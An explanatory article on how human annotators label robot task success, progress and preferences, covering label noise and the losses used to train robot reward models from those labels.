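# Human success labels for training robot reward models: cost, consistency and label noise

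## What is a human success label, and why do robots need it?

A human success label is a person's judgement of whether a robot completed a task. The person, or annotator, watches an episode (one recorded attempt, usually video together with the robot's actions) and marks it as a success or a failure. Researchers collect many of these labels and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score attempts that nobody has watched, and researchers use those scores to train the robot. A reward model that outputs only yes or no is called a success detector.

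### Training without a scoreboard

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and its policy, the network that chooses its actions, outputs a movement. The robot then observes the result and moves again, until the episode ends. During the episode or only at the end, it also receives a number called the reward. The designer specifies the task only through this number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

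A video game keeps score, so a program learning to play it can use the score as its reward. Household tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A program would have to compute the reward for these tasks from the robot's sensors, and there is no obvious formula for telling from pixels whether an egg is scrambled.

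Experimenters have often worked around this with extra hardware. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras that track a poured liquid, motion-capture systems that follow objects, and accelerometers that measure the state of a door. Each new task needs its own setup. Learning directly from camera images is attractive because it doesn't need a separate vision system, but computing the reward this way requires one.

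Simulators remove the sensing problem, because a program can read the exact position of every object, but someone still has to decide which positions count as success. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms where one player gives instructions and another carries them out. A person watching a video can judge whether an object was lifted without setting a minimum height, but to test "lift" automatically, a programmer must state exactly how high the object has to rise and how that height changes with the object. A rise of a few centimetres might look like a lift for a chair but a nudge for a ball.

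Real-robot experiments also use fixed thresholds for success. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robotic hand succeeded at turning a valve if it stopped within 15° of the goal, and at moving beads if all of them lay within 2 cm of their goals. These thresholds are reasonable, but a valve that stops 16° from the goal counts as a failure. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) point out that two policies that both do the task, in different ways, can have different success rates purely because of the benchmark's choice of threshold.

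Programmed tests miss some of what people notice when they judge an agent. The DeepMind team had people interact live with a range of agents and judge them, then checked which cheaper measure ranked the agents the same way. Scripted tests had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the live judgements, while success labels that annotators gave to recorded attempts reached 0.81. The comparison slightly favours the labels, because the team built the recorded scenarios around the same categories of instruction as the live sessions. The follow-up paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), found that agents trained on the scripted scores did well on the scripted tasks but struggled when people gave their own instructions. There were only six scripted tasks, so part of that failure probably came from limited coverage and would remain even if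 every threshold were perfect.

The most direct alternative is to have a person give the reward. In one comparison condition of the real-robot experiments in *RoboReward* (2026), a human labeller gave +1 at the end of each successful attempt. Success rose from 5% to 75% on a pick-and-place task and from 10% to 90% on opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a similar setup in which the person presses a key.

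Human labels work, but training a robot can require more of them than people can practically provide. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Singh and colleagues reported that a typical training run includes tens or even hundreds of thousands of states. This line of work relies on the observation that people often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that can tell. A person therefore labels a small sample, and a reward model trained on those labels judges the rest.

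### From episode to policy

The full chain has four links, and errors can enter at each of them.

1. A robot or simulated agent attempts the task and the system records the episode. The recording may not show what matters. A gripper can hide the object at the decisive moment, or the camera can point the wrong way.
2. Annotators watch the episode and label it. They can press the wrong button, mark the wrong moment, or read the instruction differently from the person who wrote it.
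3. Researchers train the reward model on the labels. It picks up some of the annotators' errors and adds its own, particularly on behaviour unlike anything in the recordings.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy moves towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake.

The improved policy then behaves differently from the one in the recordings, so the process has to be repeated. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes a reward model built this way as "local" because its judgements are useful only for behaviour close to the current policy's, so annotation has to continue as training proceeds. The policy learns from the scores and has no access to the task definition, so if the scores reward a cup placed next to the coaster, the robot will learn to put it there.

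### Four labels for one tissue roll

In one episode from the same DeepMind paper, a person asks the agent, "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub." Annotators marked picking up the roll and placing it correctly as progress, and they marked dropping it on the floor as negative. Suppose, with invented timings, that the agent picks up the roll at 12 seconds, drops it at 20, picks it up again at 31 and sets it on the rim of the tub at 40.

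| Kind of label | Question for the annotator | What the record would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Did the agent do it? | Success |
| Moment of success | When did it first get there? | 40 seconds |
| Progress over time | Is it getting closer or further away? | Up at 12, down at 20, up at 31, up at 40 |
| Preference | Which of two attempts is better? | A second attempt with no drop beats this one |

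A plain success label is quick to give, but it does not record the drop. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises end-of-task signals mainly because they cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. On a long task, which a beginner policy almost never finishes, the robot may make many attempts without any useful feedback. Progress labels provide this feedback. They can be marks like those in the table, numerical scores, or a reward sketch, which is a curve of perceived progress that the annotator draws over the episode. They require many more judgements per episode than success labels, and each judgement is more subjective.

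The moment of success in the table depends on whether annotators count a mistake the robot later corrects as a failure. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, annotators placed a single marker at the first success or the first failure, whichever came first. Under that rule, if dropping the tissue roll is a failure, the marker goes at 20 seconds and the episode counts as failed, even though the roll is on the tub at the end. If the drop is only a setback, the same video is a success. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators say in advance how they treat retries, and notes that 90% success with retries is a different achievement from 90% at the first attempt.

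Preferences record differences that success labels miss. In *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for comparing robot policies in the real world, evaluators gave each attempt a rough score for partial success and also said which of two policies they preferred. In one session both policies completed the task, and the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try. In another, neither robot put the cloth on the screwdriver as asked, but the evaluator preferred the one whose cloth landed near the banana. Because evaluators can prefer one failure to another, a preference alone does not show whether either attempt succeeded.

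Two robot attempts at the same task are not always comparable. A researcher can give a language model the same text twice and compare the two outputs. But a robot may move objects during its first attempt, so someone has to put everything back before the second. Even from the same starting point, long interactions can become so different that comparing them makes little sense.

Reward models differ in the same ways as the labels. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their output indicates, including whether the task is done, how far along it is, and which execution is better. Any of these outputs may be called a "reward", but a score that ranks attempts correctly can still be useless for deciding when the robot should stop.

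### Turning preferences into numbers

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, while a preference only says that one attempt beat another. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden worth, its utility U, and that an annotator is more likely to choose the attempt with the higher utility, the more so the wider the gap:

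P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid converts any difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. If the utilities are equal, the annotator is equally likely to choose either option. If A's utility is higher by 1, the annotator has a 73% chance of choosing A, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is about 95%. During training, the annotators' choices are known, and the algorithm looks for utilities that would have made those choices likely. Christiano and colleagues calculated the utility of a short clip by summing the rewards that their model predicted across it.

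The formula uses only the difference between utilities. Adding 100 to every attempt's utility changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero and no point at which the task counts as done. The model can learn from preferences alone that a clean placement of the tissue roll is better than a clumsy one, but not whether either is good enough.

The formula also assumes that annotators almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues didn't believe this, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random whatever the clips show, which caps the model's confidence in any choice at 95%.

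### Slips and ambiguity

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels the task definition calls for. It has two sources, which need different treatment.

A slip is a label that the annotator would correct if they saw the episode again. For example, the roll is on the tub and the annotator means to mark a success, but hits the failure key.

A success label is ambiguous when the instruction does not determine whether the robot succeeded. In the tissue-roll episode, the paper's text gives the instruction as "put it on the bathtub", but the figure caption gives it as "put it in the bath tub". A roll balanced on the rim satisfies the first wording and arguably fails the second, so two careful annotators could disagree without either being wrong. The same paper raises the problem with a request to set a cup down "near you", which does not specify a distance.

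Asking annotators to review their own work is one way to tell labeling errors from real disagreement. The clearest demonstration uses language data, not robot video. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and write a reason for every label. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason. The annotators withdrew about 11% of their own reasons. Once those were removed, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Considerable disagreement therefore remained among labels that annotators still defended. The sentences came from a set on which earlier annotators had already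 disagreed, so the percentages are a poor guide to robot labels, but the procedure would be easy to use on video.

Strictness is hard to class as either a mistake or ambiguity. When the DeepMind team reviewed its annotators' errors, it found that some had marked an arrangement of objects as a failure because a potted plant lay on its side. The team listed this separately from outright mistakes and ambiguity, but it is more like ambiguity. Unless the instructions had a rule about potted plants, the annotator broke no rule and would probably give the same label next time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), again with language data, found persistent differences in how strictly individual annotators judge.

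The distinction between slips and ambiguity matters because a second annotator will usually catch a slip, whereas ten more annotators will only show how differently people interpret the word "on". Ambiguity also makes noise hard to define. As long as the task definition doesn't cover the rim, no label for that episode is wrong. If a researcher later rules that the roll has to be inside the tub, labels that annotators gave in good faith become noise.

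### False success and false failure

Given a definition of success, a two-valued label can be wrong in two ways. A false success is a failed episode that a label or score counts as a success, as when the roll is on the floor but the task is recorded as done. A false failure is a successful episode counted as a failure. Both terms apply to errors by annotators, reward models and programmed tests. Mensah and Kress-Gazit use "false failures" for completed tasks that fall on the wrong side of a simulator's threshold.

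*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which studies a model that checks a robot's work as it goes, identifies false successes as the harmful kind of error because they cut an action short or cancel a retry that the robot needed. A false failure in that setting mostly wastes time on an unnecessary retry. The difference is greater when the reward model is used for training. Singh and colleagues explain that training pushes the policy toward states that the reward model rates as successes, so the policy learns to exploit false successes.

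False successes can also make up a large share of recorded successes early in training, because most attempts fail. The pick-and-place robot in *RoboReward* started out completing 5 attempts in 100. If annotators mislabel 5% of successes and 5% of failures, they will on average correctly mark 4.75 of the 5 successes and wrongly mark 4.75 of the 95 failures as successes. Half of the recorded successes would then be false, even though 95% of the labels are correct.

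## How do annotators mark success and progress?

Besides a yes-or-no label for the whole episode, most projects ask annotators to mark when something happened or how far the task had progressed. Those labels depend on the interface and the written rules as well as the annotator's judgement, so two careful annotators who follow different procedures can give the same video contradictory labels.

### One marker per video

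*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* introduced DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, in which annotators give each video a single marker. The videos come from the Playhouse, where a "setter" gives instructions and a "solver" carries them out. The team took recordings of two people in these roles and replaced the human solver with an agent. The agent repeats the human solver's actions up to a chosen moment, such as when the setter gives the instruction, and then acts freely for a fixed time. In one scenario, the instruction was to touch a particular candle with a pillow. One attempt ended with the pillow against the right candle. In another, the agent picked up a yellow candle and touched it to a cushion.

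Annotators could skip through the video. As in the tissue-roll example, they marked the first success or failure, whichever came first. Each click recorded both a time and a verdict. The team used the times to compare how quickly agents finished and the verdicts to rank them. It did not train a reward model on the verdicts, though they could be used for that.

Nothing after the marker is recorded, so if an agent puts a cup on the table and then knocks it off, the video still counts as a success. The rule also works poorly when an agent does nothing. The team reviewed 100 attempts by human players that annotators had marked as failures, and in 25 of them the player had not tried to do the task. Such a video has no first moment of failure, so the marker's time means very little.

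The set-up also limits what an annotator can judge. The setter does nothing once the agent takes over, so if the agent asks which candle to touch, nobody answers. The annotator must then judge an attempt that might have succeeded if the setter had replied.

### Marks where the answer changes

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that controls several kinds of robot arm. The team wanted the real arms to practise without a person resetting the scene after each attempt, so they had the robots undo their own work. For example, after an arm had put a gear on a shaft, its next task could be to take the gear off. The scheduling software could only assign "insert the gear" when the gear was off the shaft, so it needed a success detector that could judge every camera frame.

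A two-minute gear episode has 1,200 time steps, and labelling each one would be slow. A task that is solved at one step is almost always still solved at the next, so annotators used a crowd-sourcing interface to mark only the points where the task went from unsolved to solved or back again. Software then copied each mark forward to every step until the next mark. An episode of this length usually needed fewer than five marks, and often just one.

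Suppose the gear goes on at step 600 of 1,200 and slips off at step 900. The annotator can label every step with two marks. If the annotator clicks one second late, ten steps get the wrong label. If the annotator doesn't notice the gear slipping off, the last 300 steps all become false successes. Errors from this procedure therefore come in runs of consecutive steps, not independently at each step, and a missed change mislabels far more steps than an imprecise click.

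The main text of *RoboCat* describes a simpler version, in which annotators mark the step after which the task is solved, if it ever is. These labels can't record a solved task becoming unsolved, as when the gear slips off. In the appendix, annotators mark changes in both directions, from unsolved to solved and from solved to unsolved.

Either way, annotators mark each step as solved or unsolved, so a gear halfway down the shaft must be marked as one or the other. The labels also don't record how the robot got there. Bousmalis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only tasks whose success depends on the final state. For "insert the apple into the bowl", any ending with the apple in the bowl counts as a success. If the instruction had also said not to knock the bowl over on the way, these labels couldn't have shown whether the robot complied.

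### Drawing progress as a curve

In reward sketching, an annotator marks how far along the task is at every frame. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues developed it in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019) for a robot arm working over a 35 cm square basket, with cameras around the basket and on the robot's wrist. The tasks included lifting a green object, stacking it on a red one, lifting a cloth and plugging in a USB key.

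The project kept every recording the robot made, more than 400 hours across all tasks. To add a new task, a person first steered the arm through several examples by remote control. Annotators then sketched curves for a sample of the stored episodes, and the team trained a reward model on the sketches. That model scored every stored recording, including those made for other tasks, some of them years earlier. The team then trained a policy on the scored recordings without running the robot. Human labelling per task stayed fixed as the usable data grew.

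The annotator sees a video with a graph underneath and draws a curve of the robot's progress while moving through the episode. Moving the cursor along the graph shows the frame for that moment. The curve's height runs from 0 to 1, and a green zone at the top is reserved for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. The curve therefore gives each frame both a progress label and a success label. The curve can also fall, for example when the robot drops a block.

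Annotators also sketched curves for episodes recorded during other tasks, so that the reward model would learn from a wider range of situations. For example, a recording of the arm lifting the green object might need a curve for the stacking task, where lifting is only the first step. The remote-controlled demonstrations needed sketches too, because about 15% of them ended with the task unfinished and would have been mislabeled if every demonstration had counted as a success.

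Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often used the scale differently, so one person's 0.4 could be another's 0.6. Because the heights of the sketches were less reliable than the order, the team trained the reward model on the order of frames within an episode and on whether each frame counted as a success, rather than training it to reproduce the heights. Even a rough sketch contains a lot of information about order, since an episode of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of frames.

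Sketching only works if people can tell which of two moments is further along. Walking is a poor fit because the same pose recurs with every stride and no stride is nearer to a goal than the last. Cabi and colleagues also excluded tasks where varying speed matters. They give no reason, but it is probably that annotators draw against still frames, which don't show how fast the arm is moving.

### Marking moments as better or worse

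*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the Playhouse project, by the same DeepMind team as the Standardised Test Suite. The agent first learned by imitating recordings of human pairs. People then acted as setters for the agent, giving it tasks in five-minute sessions. Sometimes they could ask for anything, and sometimes they improvised on a prompt, such as asking the other player to hand them something. Annotators marked recordings of these sessions. The team trained a reward model on the marks and used it to improve the agent.

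Annotators also marked recordings of two people playing together, which mostly show good behaviour. They marked sessions in which a second person could take over from a struggling agent as well, and these show a mistake followed by its correction.

Annotators watched a recording of the solver's first-person view next to the dialogue. They moved through the recording with the mouse and clicked to leave a positive or negative mark wherever they thought one belonged. The written guidelines called for a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction.

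The instructions illustrated this with the request to "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom":

- Picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf are positive.
- Picking up anything else, wandering into a different room and putting the duck somewhere other than the shelf are negative. So are saying random, irrelevant words and knocking over other objects.

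Annotators used a separate rule for speech, marking each thing the solver said positive if it was correct and relevant, and negative otherwise. If the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room and there is one, answering "No" is negative. If the setter asks the solver to put "the ball" in the box, asking whether that means the white one or the red one is positive, even though the ball hasn't moved.

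These examples make clear that knocking things over counts against the agent even if the duck ends up on the shelf, which many task definitions leave open. But the examples can conflict with the general rule. If the shelf is full and the solver has to take a book down first, the general rule makes this step positive because it brings the solver closer to finishing, while the examples make it negative because a book isn't an orange duck. The paper warns that this kind of conflict may make an agent reluctant to take a step that annotators often mark as a regression, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

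Marks also don't record how much progress was made, so picking up the duck counts as much as putting it on the shelf. Annotators use the same positive mark for a finished task and for a step towards one, so the marks alone don't show whether the duck ever reached the shelf. The team had to collect separate success labels to measure how good its agents were. Annotators left about 14 marks in five minutes, and a gap between marks could mean either that nothing changed or that the annotator skimmed past something.

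The differences between these procedures are easiest to see on a single video. We can reuse the invented timings for the tissue roll and suppose that the roll slides off the tub at 47 seconds and the recording ends at 60.

| Procedure | What the record would hold |
|---|---|
| One marker | Success at 40 seconds, or failure at 20 if the drop counts as a failure |
| Marks where the answer changes | Solved from 40 to 47 seconds, unsolved before and after |
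| Reward sketch | A rise at 12, a dip at 20, a rise at 31, in the green zone from 40 to 47, then a fall |
| Positive and negative marks | Positive at 12, 31 and 40, negative at 20 and 47 |

If the drop at 20 seconds is only a setback, this episode is a success under the Standardised Test Suite's rule, because the agent completed the task once, but a failure under *RoboCat*'s definition, because the roll is not on the tub at the end. Neither annotator has made an error, but pooling their labels would mean training a reward model on contradictory answers. Without the time of each change, resolving the contradictions would require watching the videos again.

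### Comparing two clips

In pairwise comparison, the annotator watches two recordings side by side and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues used this method. The recordings can come from the same agent, from two different agents, or from an agent and a person. The annotator doesn't need a scale, a threshold or a definition of what counts as halfway.

Pairwise comparison requires two clips that are similar enough to compare. The Playhouse project rejected the method because two of its sessions would differ in room, conversation and task, and the team thought annotators could not meaningfully judge between them. One remedy, possible in a simulator, is to start both attempts from an identical scene. The Standardised Test Suite restored each scene and ran every agent from it ten times. The resulting recordings could have been paired, but the team had annotators label each one separately.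 Saving and restoring scenes took substantial engineering work even in simulation, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes it as probably intractable outside simulation.

In *RoboCat*'s practice scheme on real robots, one task resets the scene for another, which leaves the objects in many different positions. Bousmalis and colleagues wanted this because it exposed the policy to more varied starting conditions. But it also makes episodes harder to compare, because an annotator comparing two gear insertions would partly be comparing how awkwardly the gear lay at the start.

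For the Playhouse, DeepMind compared two moments of the same recording. The team takes a positive mark to mean that the annotator prefers the situation after the mark to the one before it. The sketching project uses its curves in much the same way. In both cases, the room, objects and instruction are the same for both moments, so no one has to reset anything.

A preference between two attempts also doesn't show what the annotator meant by "better". If one attempt is faster and the other gentler, either quality could have decided the choice. According to Liang and colleagues, a recent method, Freeform Preference Learning, addresses this by having annotators name the qualities themselves and give a preference on each.

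### Judging on the spot

A person who is present while the robot works can label the attempt immediately. In the experiments described earlier, a person pressed a key or gave +1 at the end of a success. In the Playhouse's live tests, the setters reported after each interaction whether it had succeeded. Someone who gave the instruction has an advantage over any later annotator, because they know what they meant by a phrase like "near you".

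Annotators who label live can't rewind, and the live setting affects what they are judging. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that scores varied between people, and between sessions with the same person. People also tended to give somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents. Success rates from live labels will therefore tend to overstate how well weak agents perform, even if every label is correct.

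An operator can also label behaviour by intervening. In some Playhouse sessions, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint and was told to take control when the agent was clearly failing, finish the task and hand control back. The team recorded who was in control and later searched for these takeovers to find situations that the agent handled badly. Cabi and colleagues also let operators step in, and found the resulting data useful for fixing unusual cases.

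Corrections have a larger role in *π∗0.6* (2025), a report from Physical Intelligence on a policy that folds laundry in homes, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The company argues that a policy that simply copied its own past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes, so the recordings need some signal about what was good and bad. Its method, Recap, uses two signals. Expert operators take over by remote control to show how to fix a mistake or do better, and the training algorithm uses the overall outcome of each episode to work out which behaviour helped. Liang and colleagues describe this second part as training a network to predict how well an episode will turn out from a given moment, then separating actions by how they compare with that prediction.

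Corrections and outcome labels can't replace each other. A takeover shows that the operator thought the robot needed help at that moment, but the robot might not have failed if left alone, and a patient operator will step in later than a nervous one. An outcome label covers the whole episode, including any part the operator did. If the robot crumples a shirt and the operator then folds it, a plain success label would credit the policy with the operator's work. The label is only useful for judging the policy if the recording also shows who was in control at each point.

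### What recent systems use

All of these forms remain in use. Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress rewards lists numerical scores, success cutoffs, keyframes, boundaries between subtasks, reward sketches and comparisons among the annotations people now provide. Often, people mark only a few important frames and software fills in the rest. Sometimes a model generates the stage labels, and people check and correct them.

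*RoboCat* copies a mark forward to later frames, so its labels jump from unsolved to solved. Many newer systems instead interpolate between marks, so the labels rise steadily. Suppose an annotator marks the end of one subtask at 10 seconds and the end of the next at 30, and the system assigns these moments progress of 0.2 and 0.6. The frame at 20 seconds gets 0.4, even if the robot dropped the object at 15 seconds and spent the next ten looking for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven, with long plateaus while a robot searches or lines something up. Interpolated labels miss these plateaus. The resulting errors come from the interpolation rather than from annotators, who never judged those frames.

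Several newer forms of label in Liang and colleagues' survey record details that the older procedures lose. ARM, a reward model for long tasks, uses labels that class each transition as progressive, regressive or stagnant, whereas in the Playhouse stagnation was only an unmarked gap. ReTVL uses labels that mark where a robot retries, which a single marker at the first success or failure would leave out. For SARM, people label which stage of the task the robot has reached. RoboMIND, a collection of robot recordings, includes about 5,000 real failures with their causes. *RoboReward* grades the end of an episode on five levels, which allows for partial success.

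Most of these schemes still have no way to record that the camera view doesn't show enough to judge the task. Liang and colleagues found that few sets of labels include this information, and built a test set of 1,117 real-robot videos that does. It has separate labels for what was true of the task at each moment and for whether a given camera view was enough to judge it. None of the 27 reward models and other evaluators they tested gave any signal when the decisive view was missing. Human annotators can usually tell when they can't see something, but if the gripper is hiding the shaft and the only buttons are success and failure, they have to guess, and the guess looks the same as any other label in the training data.

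## How do the marks become a reward model?

Training a reward model means adjusting a network until its scores fit what the annotators recorded. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the human label. The training algorithm works through the labelled video in batches, changing the network's weights slightly after each one to reduce the average loss.

The loss determines how much of a label the model has to reproduce. A reward sketch is a curve with a height for every frame, and a loss can use the heights themselves, only their order, or only whether the curve reached the top. The standard losses treat every label as correct, but there are versions that correct for noisy labels.

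### Success labels

For success labels the standard loss is cross-entropy. The model outputs a probability p that a frame or clip shows success, and the loss is

−ln(p) if the label is success

−ln(1 − p) if the label is failure

If the model outputs 0.9 and the label is success, the loss is 0.11. If the label is failure, the loss is 2.30. The loss has no upper limit, so the examples where the model's output is confident but doesn't match the label tend to change its weights the most. In some of those examples, the model will have been right and the annotator will have hit the wrong key.

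Before training starts, software has to turn the annotators' clicks into examples. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, wanted to train Flamingo, a vision-language model, which takes video and text and answers in text. They therefore recast success detection as question answering and called the format SuccessVQA. Their labels gave a verdict on each episode and, for successes, the frame where success first occurred. Where an episode had several annotators, the conversion began by merging their labels:

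1. The majority decides whether the episode is a success or a failure.
2. Among the annotators who marked a success, the median of their first-success frames becomes the point of success. Every later frame also counts as a success, unless the robot undoes the task, for example by taking the gear off again.
3. Software cuts the episode into separate pieces of 211 frames, about seven seconds each, and keeps one frame per second. This leaves clips of eight frames, the length used in Flamingo's original training.
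4. Each clip gets a question made from a template, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The answer is "yes" if the clip ends in success frames and "no" otherwise.

Suppose four annotators watch an episode. One marks a failure, and the others mark success at frames 500, 560 and 900, the last because they clicked late. The episode counts as a success, and the median mark, frame 560, is the point of success. The third clip runs from frame 423 to frame 633, so its answer is "yes". Using the mean, frame 653, would have changed that answer to "no", so the median protects the labels from one late click. But the training examples don't record the failure mark, so a vote of three to one can produce the same examples as a unanimous one.

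Counting every later frame as a success suits tasks defined by their final state, such as putting a gear on a shaft. It works less well for the Playhouse request to touch a candle with a pillow. If the agent touches the candle in the third clip and then wanders off, the fourth clip also gets a "yes", even though it shows no touching. This error comes from converting the marks into labels rather than from the annotators' judgment.

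A vision-language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so cross-entropy applies here too, with p as the probability of the correct answer. Du and colleagues trained only the layers that handle vision. Their 546,887 Playhouse episodes yielded 1,421,111 clips.

To judge a whole episode, they combined the answers for its clips. For robot tasks defined by a final state, they used only the first and last clips, and counted a success if the task was undone in the first and done in the last. An episode that starts with a gear already on its shaft therefore doesn't count as a success. For Playhouse tasks, a "yes" on any clip made the whole episode a success, so one wrong "yes" is enough to mislabel a failed episode. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of clips from failed episodes, and these errors are independent, it will call about 14% of failed three-clip episodes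 successes. An earlier detector built specifically for the Playhouse avoided this problem by taking 32 frames from the whole episode and giving a single probability of success.

### Reward sketches

The obvious loss for a sketch would penalise the distance between the model's score and the height that the annotator drew. This is regression. To avoid depending on each annotator's scale, Cabi and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same episode instead. If s is the sketched value and r is the model's score, the loss for frames A and B is

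ranking loss = max(0, r(A) − r(B) + 0.1), if s(B) exceeds s(A) by more than 0.2

This is a hinge loss. It is zero when the model scores B at least 0.1 above A, and grows linearly as the difference falls below 0.1.

Suppose an annotator sketched 0.3 for frame A and 0.7 for frame B, and the model scores them 0.48 and 0.50. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.48 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.08. A second annotator sketches 0.2 and 0.5 for the same frames. These values also differ by more than 0.2, so the loss is again 0.08 and the model receives the same correction. Under regression, the first annotator's sketch would pull the score for frame B up towards 0.7, while the second's would leave it at 0.50. The total squared error for frame B would be lowest at 0.6, which neither annotator drew.

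Ranking doesn't completely remove the effect of scale. If a third annotator draws a flatter curve, with 0.40 and 0.55 for these frames, the difference is below the threshold and the pair isn't used in training. Annotators who draw steep curves therefore supply more of the comparisons.

As with preferences between attempts, order alone can't show when the task is done. Because the ranking loss never compares frames from different episodes, a model could satisfy it perfectly and still score the end of a failed episode above the end of a successful one. Cabi and colleagues added a second loss to prevent this:

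success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r) if s is above 0.85

success loss = max(0, r − 0.7) if s is below 0.85

One loss penalizes the reward model when it scores a frame that the annotator marked as successful below 0.9, or any other frame above 0.7. The team weighted this loss ten times as heavily as the ranking loss.

The exact height of the sketch matters again at this boundary. If one annotator draws 0.86 for a nearly inserted USB key and another draws 0.84, the first label requires a score of at least 0.9 and the second requires a score of at most 0.7. No score satisfies both, and every score between 0.7 and 0.9 gives the same total loss. The green zone in the sketching interface should make such conflicts less arbitrary, since an annotator who draws into it deliberately marks the task as done, but two annotators can still disagree about whether the key is in.

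### Progress marks

The Playhouse project turned its positive and negative marks into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that compares moments within one recording. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. The network assigns a utility to everything the agent has observed up to a given moment. In the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the loss for a pair of moments depends on which marks lie between them. Here u1 is the utility at the earlier moment and u2 the utility at the later one:

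| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln sigmoid(u2 − u1) |
| Only negative | −ln sigmoid(u1 − u2) |
| None | C × (u2 − u1)² |
| Both kinds | Training skips the pair |

Suppose the utility rises from 1.0 to 1.8 across a positive mark. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the loss is 0.37. The same rise would give a loss of 1.17 if the mark were negative, and 0.64 × C if there were no mark, where C is the constant weight on unmarked pairs.

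The first 45 seconds of the tissue-roll episode have positive marks at 12, 31 and 40 seconds and a negative mark at 20. The moments at 10 and 15 seconds have only a positive mark between them, so the later one should have the higher utility. The utility should fall from 15 to 25 seconds, because only the negative mark is between them. Training skips the pair at 10 and 25 seconds, because it has one mark of each kind between them and the marks don't show which change was larger. The moments at 25 and 45 seconds have two positive marks between them, but the loss is the same as for one.

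The squared penalty treats the absence of a mark as a label. If an annotator misses a step forward, training pushes the model to give the moments before and after it the same utility. The penalty is still useful because without it the utility could drift up and down during long stretches when nothing happens.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

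If picking up the roll raises the utility from 1.0 to 1.8, the agent receives 0.8, and if dropping it brings the utility back to 1.0, the agent loses 0.8. The rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, so the agent can't build up a high total by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll. In training, each step counted for 4% less than the one before, so the gain and loss don't cancel exactly, but holding on to the roll is still better than dropping it. The sketching project instead used the model's score directly as the reward at each step, so a robot receives more reward the longer it stays in a good state.

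The Playhouse team also trained a model to predict the marks directly, by estimating the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each time step. Agents trained with this model did better than agents that had only imitated people, but significantly worse than agents trained on utilities. The gap is probably because the exact timing of a click is partly arbitrary. A click half a second late hardly affects a comparison between moments several seconds apart, but it counts as an error when the model has to predict the click.

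In both versions, the reward model started from the weights of an agent that had already learned to imitate people. Training combined the loss on human marks with the imitation loss and a loss for matching images to language, all weighted equally. The reward model therefore didn't have to learn what a duck or a shelf looks like from the marks alone.

### Progress and comparisons in one model

Someone has to go through each training episode to add sketches or marks, and most robot recordings have no such labels. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and trained a reward model on them without collecting new preferences. The collection includes successful demonstrations and failed attempts.

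The reward model, Robometer, starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the model can't judge quality by length. The total loss is the sum of the progress, success and preference losses.

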